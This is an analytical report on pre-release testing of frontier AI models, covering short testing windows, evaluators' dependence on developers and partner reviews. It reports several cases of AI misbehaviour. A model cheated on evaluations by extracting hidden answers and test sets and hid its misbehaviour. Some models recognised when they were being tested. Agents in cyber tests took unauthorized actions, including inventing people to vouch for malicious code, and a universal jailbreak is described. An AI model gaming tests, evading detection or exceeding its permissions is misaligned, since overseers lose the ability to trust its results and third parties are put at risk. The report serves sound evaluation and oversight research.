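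AISI got more out of its three days because it already had a set of tasks. It checked whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research and found no cases. It also compared the model with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in fewer interactions (2.3%, against 11.0%), but when asked to tell a test from real use in a pair of conversations, it was right more often (80% of the time, against 72%). Its greater ability to recognize tests made the sabotage finding harder to trust, and AISI would have needed different tests to settle that doubt.

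Time also affects elicitation, the search for the instructions, tools and settings that get the best performance from a model. If evaluators do this badly, a dangerous model can look safe. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times investigation whose sources said that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some concerning capabilities only after two months. Unless testers have become much faster since then, a week-long test would miss capabilities like these.

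Testers need many repeat runs to detect rare behavior. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran three scenarios that tempt a model to murder, blackmail or leak secrets, ten times each. The model never took the bad action. If we treat the 30 runs as independent and the scenarios as equally tempting, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 10% (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). METR would have needed about 300 runs without a bad action to bring that limit below 1%.

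People then have to review the results, and their review can change the main result considerably. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes successfully half the time. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff read those runs and confirmed 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

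Cheating was a much bigger problem in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with fewer restrictions), and access to the model's raw reasoning. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set.

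| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI.

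With more time, METR could perhaps have written tasks that are harder to cheat on. Sol's misbehavior was fairly easy to spot, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared incidents from inside the company. But METR also raised the possibility that a later model could seem better behaved because it had learned to avoid detection. A longer testing window wouldn't settle this. According to METR, no conventional pre-release test can, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

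### What a long window costs

A developer can give testers more time by sending the model earlier or by releasing it later, and each has its own cost.

If a developer sends the model earlier, testers may study a version that customers never get. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a model can change shortly before release. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a new one on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14, only two days after hearing about the bug, although the nominal testing window was nine weekdays.

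Early access is still useful because evaluators can build their tests on an early checkpoint and repeat them on the final one, as METR did with Codex-Max. AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the released model. This works only if the final version exists some days before launch and the evaluator is still allowed to use it.

In the previous section's illustration, each day of delay in releasing a new model would have cost the developer between $7.8 million and $18.5 million in margin. A delay of a full 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, would cost about $220 million to $520 million. The actual cost should be lower, since the developer needs part of that time anyway for its own tests and safeguards, and outside testing can run alongside them.

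Developers also have to assign staff to protect the model and supervise outsiders' access. Charnock and colleagues note that the staff who know how to set up this access may be busy with other work. They suggest that a company appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms, so that negotiation takes up less of the testing time.

Testing can itself cause accidents, and more runs mean more chances for one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes cyber tests at AISI in which AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators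 found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls. A developer that refuses longer access for fear of such incidents has a safety reason as well as a commercial one, although better containment could reduce the risk without shortening the test.

### What insiders told reporters

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-documented case of a company setting a launch date before it had the test results. The Washington Post reported, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. It cited three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company invited staff to a launch party before testing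 started. The tests then took one week.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, answered that a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had expected the problem and in April agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the process and had human testers ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

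Both sides therefore agree that the launch date compressed the testing schedule, but they disagree about whether that made the testing worse. The fallback plan was a real protection because OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing an alarming model, but it helped only if one hurried week was enough to notice a problem. That week covered only the tests for catastrophic risk, and red-teamers had had access to versions of GPT-4o since early March.

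The Financial Times reported in April 2025, after speaking to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person testing o3. Some testers had less than a week with o3, according to TechBriefly. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

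METR, however, spent between 15 days and three weeks testing o3 and o4-mini, longer than it had spent on o1-preview or GPT-4.5. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI may have treated its testers differently, but the Financial Times' sources don't represent all of them. Comparing o3's testing time with GPT-4's six months is also a little unfair, because in 2022 OpenAI had no comparable model on sale and knew much less about what to look for.

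By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an unstated number of testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model, so they soon reached its cap on requests. They may get much less done in a week under such a cap than in a week with full access. The article doesn't name the developers or models behind the shorter testing periods, or include a developer's reply about testing time, so it is the weakest of the three reports as evidence about any particular launch.

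### Whether commercial pressure explains the short windows

Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People who worked on the tests were well placed to see that testing was rushed, but they may have known less about why. Testing periods could also be short for reasons that have little to do with sales.

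With automation, a short testing window in 2026 can contain more testing than a long one did in 2022, at least where the developer's tools suit the question. For its own alignment tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model conduct and score about 2,400 investigations. In a separate Anthropic exercise, twenty AI auditors worked in parallel, pooled their findings and chose new directions, repeating this process about fifty times. Human testers would need months for this much work.

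However, the same system card is evidence of haste. Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle use this work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous goals, but it warned that teams working to compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Automation saved time partly by removing human checks. Anthropic did not say where the time pressure came from.

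Another possible reason is that developers now release models in smaller steps. A model barely more capable than one already on sale needs less new testing. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It reported that Sonnet 5, released in June, trailed the Opus and Mythos models on almost every benchmark. In July, it found that Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws.

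This fits the AEF-1 standard, which suggests 20 days for substantially new systems, not every update. It fits Opus 4.6 less well. That model was also a modest step up from its predecessor, but Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to confidently rule out the next danger thresholds, and the company's cyber tests were already too easy for the model. When a model is close to a threshold, even a small improvement may justify a long testing period.

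Evaluators' limited capacity probably matters more than the press reports suggest. Between May 28 and September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, or one model every 23 days on average. An evaluator that spent the full 20 business days (28 calendar days) on each would have been testing at least one Anthropic model for most of the summer, and often two, not counting any models from OpenAI or Google. METR has also spent some of its effort on broader assessments of developers' risks. Its public list includes six evaluations in partnership with a developer in 2025, but only two between January and September 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5.

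Evaluators are also short of money. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, for each attempt at a task. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Extra weeks would help little if an evaluator can't pay for the tests it wants to run. But the rapid releases that overload evaluators are a commercial decision, so staff shortages and commercial pressure aren't fully separate explanations.

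The table may not be representative, because nobody disclosed how long outside testers had access to many models. Evaluators may be more likely to mention the length of access when it was so short that readers need a warning, which would make normal practice look worse than it is. Developers may prefer to publish the windows they are proud of, which would make it look better. Without the missing figures, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

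Sometimes an evaluator gets no time to test a model before release, and in 2026 politics was at least part of the reason. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, although similar US organizations had access. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time an Anthropic model had been released without AISI's pre-release tests. The accident with Mythos 5 a few weeks earlier might explain the decision. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations might also explain it, but Ticong pointed out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

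The reason AISI had missed these launches became clearer three weeks later. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House asked the two companies not to share GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Both companies launched the models on September 22. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that US officials wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Without these reports, a reader might have blamed commercial haste.

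None of this evidence ties an evaluation window to a date a commercial partner set or needed. In the Washington Post's account, OpenAI's leaders chose the date, and the Financial Times' sources talked about rivals. Neither report mentions Microsoft, or any other partner, asking OpenAI to finish testing sooner. Preparing a same-day launch on several cloud platforms could well make a date harder to move, but nobody has documented a case in which it cut a test short. Showing that would require something like a contract with a delivery date, or messages in which the developer refused testers more time because a partner was waiting.

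GPT-5 is a mild counterexample, since a large partner was closely involved and outside testing was still unusually long. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks attacking several checkpoints of the model, and METR had its longest recent testing window. Microsoft's involvement may not have caused the long window, since OpenAI would have wanted to test such a major release carefully anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model. A developer that can manage that many early users can presumably manage a few evaluators for longer than eight days. However, evaluators often want versions without safeguards, which are riskier to hand out than a nearly finished product. Early access for partners therefore suggests that developers have some room to give evaluators more time, but it doesn't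 show that partners caused the short testing windows.

### Testers need the developer's goodwill

Evaluators are in a weak position to insist on more time. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributed short testing windows, restricted access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence.

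METR takes no payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the developer. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

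The formal terms gave OpenAI more power than it apparently used. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, a warning it had also given about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

Some confidentiality is reasonable. OpenAI will share details of how it trains a model only if it can trust the evaluator not to pass them on to Google. METR supports such reviews for that reason, and without the agreement it would probably have learned less about Sol. METR was still able to publish unflattering findings, including that Sol cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehavior. Apollo was also free to publish that its tests of Opus 4.6 were inconclusive. But outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator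 asked for another two weeks of testing and then dropped the request to protect its access to the next model.

Evaluators also depend on developers for information. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR received answers to the most important ones on November 10, four days before it shared its preliminary report. It did not independently verify the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true. METR would have had little time to pursue a doubtful answer in a window of nine weekdays.

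An evaluator that can't get enough access before release can test the model after it is public, as METR has done with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. By then, however, customers can already use any dangerous capability the model has. The product's safeguards may also hide what the model can do, and Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

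## How partners review a model before they ship it

Cloud platforms and product makers employ safety staff, and some of them test a model before the public can use it. Microsoft, the best-documented example, has reviewed OpenAI's models for years and also decides which other developers' models to sell on Azure.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described its reviews in a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. It ran a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, whose procedures dated from 2021, before any law or public pledge called for them. A model that reached a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as use in a Microsoft product.

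Before a review, teams at the two companies wrote up how they had looked for, measured and reduced the model's risks. Their write-ups included adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the teams thought these appropriate. The review also covered "model capability discovery", which presumably meant searching for abilities the developer didn't already know about. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, went through the process.

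Microsoft alone then reviewed the model again inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. It was also arranging for its AI Red Team to test every generative AI product it classed as high risk. The team dates from 2018 and is separate from the groups that build the models and products.

A model that passes both reviews has had more scrutiny than it would from the developer's tests alone, and the product review comes close to testing the launch configuration. But Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds, who sat on the joint board, or what happened if the two companies disagreed. The board also worked from documents written by the teams it was judging, so it would have had trouble spotting a problem those teams had missed.

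It is unclear whether the joint board still operates. In April 2024 Microsoft's rules still required a Deployment Safety Board to approve any AI model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, which summarizes a report by The Information. That report describes the board as Microsoft's own, and some later accounts describe it as OpenAI's. OpenAI formed a new safety and security committee in 2024, and the partnership terms it published in April 2026 don't mention a joint board. The companies may have dropped the joint board, or each may have kept its own version.

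The April 2024 report also shows how easily a company can miss its own review. Microsoft researchers in Beijing put an open model online and removed it hours later, explaining that they had "accidentally missed" the safety testing. Apparently no technical barrier prevented them from publishing without approval. Anyone who had downloaded the model before it was removed could keep it.

### Bing's chatbot

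Microsoft started exploring GPT-4 in late summer 2022, according to *The new Bing* (2023), its account of the safeguards on its search engine's chatbot. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI tried to get harmful answers out of the model with no safeguards added. Microsoft then tested the chatbot, with experts attacking it in numerous rounds and other testers using it as ordinary customers would.

Microsoft also automated some of the testing. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and an AI agent played the user. GPT-4 then labeled the results, following guidelines that Microsoft refined until the model's labels largely matched human labels.

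Meanwhile, people in India were already using a Bing chatbot. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, based on "earlier models". By November 2022 the test included a chatbot codenamed Sydney, and users were complaining that it went wrong in long conversations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Fortune (2023) reports that the chatbot told one user, Gupta, "You are alone and powerless", and when Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, it called that "a futile and desperate attempt".

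Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, at first for people on a waiting list. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, soon had a long exchange with it that left him "deeply unsettled". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns, each a question and a reply. On February 22 it announced that the chatbot was coming to phones (Associated Press, *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing*, 2023).

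In the April 2023 version of its account, Microsoft wrote that it had learned during the preview that very long sessions could lead to replies that were repetitive, unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Users in India had complained about much the same thing months earlier, during a public test, though Scott may have been right that a laboratory wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Microsoft had worked with GPT-4 for about five months before the launch, far longer than most outside evaluators get today, so a lack of testing time doesn't explain the failure well. The fix was a simple cap on the number of turns, so finding the problem earlier need not have delayed the launch much. The complaints from India either didn't reach the people who decided on the launch or didn't change their minds.

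OpenAI also warned Microsoft that Bing might give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it used the early model, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* adds that Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing.

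In this case, OpenAI urged caution but Microsoft went ahead, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT had given Microsoft a commercial reason to hurry. However, the reports don't show that Microsoft cut a test short, and some employees thought lessons from the public's use of ChatGPT could be applied to Bing.

The launch also reversed the usual order of release, since Bing's users had GPT-4 about a month before OpenAI released it publicly to its own customers in March 2023. The two groups may not have had the same version. A forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, argues that OpenAI had by then trained GPT-4 further on human feedback and that Bing did not use the improved version.

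Microsoft defended early release as a way of testing. Yusuf Mehdi, one of its vice presidents, told Axios in February 2023 that a company can't perfect a product in a lab and has to test it on people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. This is partly right, because millions of people will have conversations that no tester thinks of, and a waiting list limits the damage while the company learns. But a small public test protects later users only if someone reads the complaints and can delay the wider launch.

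### Whether the safety board approved the test in India

The Indian test later became the main evidence that Microsoft could bypass the joint board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the claim public in June 2024 in a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed the test used the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had heard from others that Microsoft ran it without the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports of strange behavior and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

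Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

At that point the claim was secondhand, and Microsoft disputed all of it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the claim was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the article. The evidence has become stronger since then because, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

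In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Microsoft had released an early model in India without completing a required safety review. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI #16* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed the company's directors for many hours without mentioning the release. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it when an employee took her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that it was "kind of completely ignored".

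Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave a similar account under oath in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it.

Users' complaints from 2022 document the test, and there is now good evidence that it used GPT-4. It is somewhat less certain that the test went ahead without the board's approval. Several former OpenAI employees say it did, one of them under oath, but neither company has published the board's records. Only Kokotajlo's account supports the claim that the board knew about the test and let the wider launch proceed.

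Shaw mentioned a predecessor to the joint board, but Microsoft had written in 2023 that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. If the board took its final form only in 2023, the rules for a small test in 2022 may have been less clear than the word "breach" suggests.

Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but worried about precedent, because OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably followed before models became more powerful. This reading of the incident seems right to me only if the process was meant to bind the partner as well as the developer, which the threshold for downstream deployment implies. Mowshowitz sees a more lasting effect, because the stories about Sydney became part of later models' training data.

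The testimony came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded its competitor xAI, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, and its lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The case was about OpenAI's mission, so a verdict for either side would not settle what Microsoft tested in India.

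Accounts of the trial sometimes mix up the Indian test with a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. But Murati said she made sure the model in question went through the board, according to AI Directory. If so, the review happened because one executive checked with the lawyers and insisted on it. No one has suggested that Microsoft asked OpenAI to skip it.

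### Testing GPT-5 and Grok 4

Microsoft's later work shows that a partner can add a good deal of testing. More than 70 Microsoft experts helped red-team several checkpoints of GPT-5 in 2025. Because they tested the model before release, OpenAI could still use the findings to change it for all its customers, including those who never use Azure.

Musk introduced xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, days after the Grok chatbot had posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025) reports that the messages alarmed people at Microsoft, which had been preparing to launch the model on Azure. Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4 throughout July, and one of Warren's sources described some of the early reports as "very ugly".

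By August 7, Microsoft was planning a private preview of Grok 4 for a handful of customers instead of a general launch, because it wanted to be sure the model was ready for businesses before selling it more widely. Warren's sources were anonymous, and Microsoft would not give a statement from a named spokesperson, so what the red team reported remains unknown.

Microsoft's handling of Grok 4 is the clearest known case of a partner's own tests contributing to a delay. Microsoft gave up sales by waiting, at a time when it wanted to be the leading host of AI models. But Grok 4 was already available from xAI, so the delay protected only Azure's customers.

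Microsoft had been less careful a few months earlier. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to test and deploy DeepSeek's R1 model unusually quickly. He then pushed to add Grok 3, which arrived on Azure in time for the first day of Microsoft's developer conference in May. A commercial deadline like the conference could leave less time for review, although Warren does not report that Microsoft skipped any tests to meet it.

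The difference between Microsoft's handling of Grok 3 and Grok 4 suggests that a public scandal made it more careful. Scandals are a poor guide to the worst dangers. Everyone could see the pro-Hitler messages, but a model that gives unusually good help with a cyberattack may cause no public embarrassment until someone uses it for one. Microsoft may also have found it easier to delay Grok 4 because it received a share of OpenAI's revenue, whereas xAI was a newer supplier whose owner was suing both OpenAI and Microsoft.

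### What platforms require of models they host

A cloud platform's rules are often stricter for the models it trains than for those it hosts. In 2023, Microsoft planned to have outside experts test highly capable models that it might train itself. They would test the models before release, including for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. Amazon's thresholds similarly cover its own models.

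For hosted models, Microsoft relied more on filters. It built content filtering into its Azure service for OpenAI's models and turned on a similar system by default for Meta's Llama 2. Filters can block harmful requests and answers even if the host knows little about the model, but they don't reveal what the model can do, and they catch only the kinds of content they can detect.

Microsoft also doesn't review every product on Azure the way it reviewed Bing. According to the same 2023 paper, when Microsoft hosts a model but doesn't design the product, it relies on documentation to help customers use the model responsibly. A tax-software company that builds an assistant on Azure would therefore have to do its own testing of the finished assistant, probably with fewer than 70 red-teamers.

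### A second check or a second way out

When both companies must approve a release, a partner's review makes it safer, because two companies are more likely to find a flaw than one and either can block the release. If either company can release the model alone, a flawed model can reach the public through one company even if the other rejects it.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a model has a serious flaw, each company's tests have a 30% chance of missing it, and a company that finds it won't release the model until someone fixes it.

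| Who can release the model | Chance that the flaw reaches the public |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 30% |
| Both companies must approve, with unrelated tests | 9% (0.3 × 0.3) |
| Both companies must approve, but the partner repeats the developer's tests | 30% |
| Either company can release it, with unrelated tests | 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) |

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board was apparently meant to make both companies' approval necessary. But Microsoft put GPT-4 in front of the public through Bing before OpenAI released it, and despite OpenAI's warning. The forum post on the partnership similarly argues that if OpenAI has to share more dangerous models with Microsoft, OpenAI's own caution before deployment matters much less, because Microsoft's decisions could determine whether an unsafe model is released.

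The table also shows why the partner should run different tests from the developer's. A board that relies on the developer's documents will tend to miss what the developer missed. Microsoft's product tests are more useful here because they can reveal failures that appear only with Bing's instructions and search results. A platform that hosts several developers' models can also compare them, which a developer can't easily do with its rivals' unreleased models.

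Even a partner with excellent tests may launch a model despite the problems they find. In 2023, Kevin Scott co-chaired Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, where leaders settle difficult questions. He was also the executive in charge of AI and had publicly defended Bing's launch. A safety body needs senior leaders involved if it is to have any authority, but Scott shared responsibility for both the product's success and its safety.

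Campbell had little faith in Microsoft as a check on OpenAI. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, she signed the staff letter asking for his return. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she testified that she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This was one employee's opinion, formed before Microsoft's work on GPT-5 and Grok 4.

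Microsoft has been more cautious with some launches than with others. It was least cautious with Bing, its own product, which it hoped would win customers from Google. It took the most care with Grok 4, which posed an obvious risk to its reputation and was one of many models on its platform. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a partner checks a model more strictly when the launch matters less to its business.

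### Access, a veto and a duty to publish

A partner needs access to a model to check it properly, preferably before the developer has fixed the final version. A cloud platform that holds the weights could in principle run far more tests than an outside evaluator who has limited access for a few days. But its contract may restrict what it can do with the weights, and it may receive the final model only shortly before launch. Microsoft's access to several checkpoints of GPT-5 was therefore more valuable than access to the finished model alone.

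Whether a partner's findings can affect a release depends on whether the partner has a veto. Microsoft can keep a model out of its own products and off Azure, as it did for a time with Grok 4. To stop the developer from releasing the model elsewhere, it would need a contractual right, and OpenAI's published partnership terms contain none. The joint board might have provided a veto if its approval was binding, but the Indian test suggests that a company could proceed without it. A technical control would be harder to ignore. For example, the system that makes a model available to users could block access until both companies had recorded their approval.

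Microsoft competes with OpenAI for some customers, so a broad safety veto would give it a way to hold back a rival product. A contract could reduce this risk by limiting the veto to agreed test results, requiring written reasons and giving an outside body the final say after a few weeks.

A duty to publish would help people who have no say in the contract. If Microsoft finds a dangerous weakness in a hosted model, its decision not to sell the model does not protect customers who buy it from another platform. They need to know what the weakness is, or at least that it exists. Microsoft published an account of Bing's safeguards, but the results of its Grok 4 tests became known only through an anonymous source, who described them in two words.

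Partners have reasons not to publish what they find. A partner that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, and full details of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. A short public notice could avoid much of both risks. It would state which version the partner tested, for how long, whether it found a serious problem and whether the developer had fixed it. The technical details would go only to the developer and other companies that host the model.

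## How the finished product differs from the model that was tested

The model inside a product may have changed several times since it was tested. The developer may release a later checkpoint than the one it tested, or change the safeguards in the last few days before release. The product maker writes its own instructions, connects the model to tools and data, and sometimes trains it further. Its customers may differ greatly from the users the testers had in mind.

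Suppose the tax-software company from the first section picks a model with an excellent system card. The card's relevance to the company's own assistant depends on what the company changes and on whether the developer ran each test with the safeguards on or off.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them, and testing it with safeguards shows how hard they are to get past. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish both kinds of result, and found that most published only one.

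The researchers demonstrated the difference on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions relevant to weapons but harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
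|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same level of knowledge, but GPT-4o complied far more often. Both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually refused, but anyone who got past o1's refusals would have received better-informed answers than Gemini could give. The experiment is only a rough demonstration, since making a weapon takes much more than answers to chemistry questions.

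The two kinds of result also go out of date for different reasons. If the tax company turns off a filter, the model's chemistry capabilities stay the same, but the results from testing with safeguards no longer apply. If the company gives the model new tools, the model may be able to do things that neither test covered.

Results from tests run with safeguards also depend on which safeguards the testers had switched on. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, its April 2026 model, experts who kept attacking the model could get it to fail on dangerous biology requests. A separate classifier, a program that checks the model's answers, caught the most serious cases. OpenAI reports that the complete set of safeguards blocked every severe biology jailbreak it had verified. A product maker that gets the classifier with the model benefits from that result, but a cloud platform that replaces the classifier with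 its own filters would have to repeat the test.

Safeguards outside the model also affect ordinary misuse. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in typical ChatGPT conversations might break its harassment policy. This figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects the real rate in ChatGPT to be lower because other safeguards catch some of the replies. That expectation doesn't apply to a product without those safeguards.

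### Changes just before launch

GPT-5.5 also shows how late changes can leave a gap in the evidence. SecureBio tested two checkpoints that OpenAI acknowledged "differ slightly from the deployed model", and planned to repeat its tests on the released version. Slight differences probably have little effect on a model's knowledge of virology, most of which it learned much earlier. They could have more effect on refusals, which a developer can still adjust in the last weeks before release.

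AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. After six hours of work, its experts had developed a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent.

The pre-release evaluation led OpenAI to make several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI for the follow-up had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

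OpenAI had other evidence, from outside experts it had hired to attack the same safeguards. It reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the severe cyber jailbreaks it had verified from their work. This shows that the known attacks no longer worked, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. A team that needed only six hours to find the first jailbreak might well have found another.

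The missing result was important because GPT-5.5 was very capable without its safeguards. It had the highest overall score of any model on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 could break into a well-protected company.

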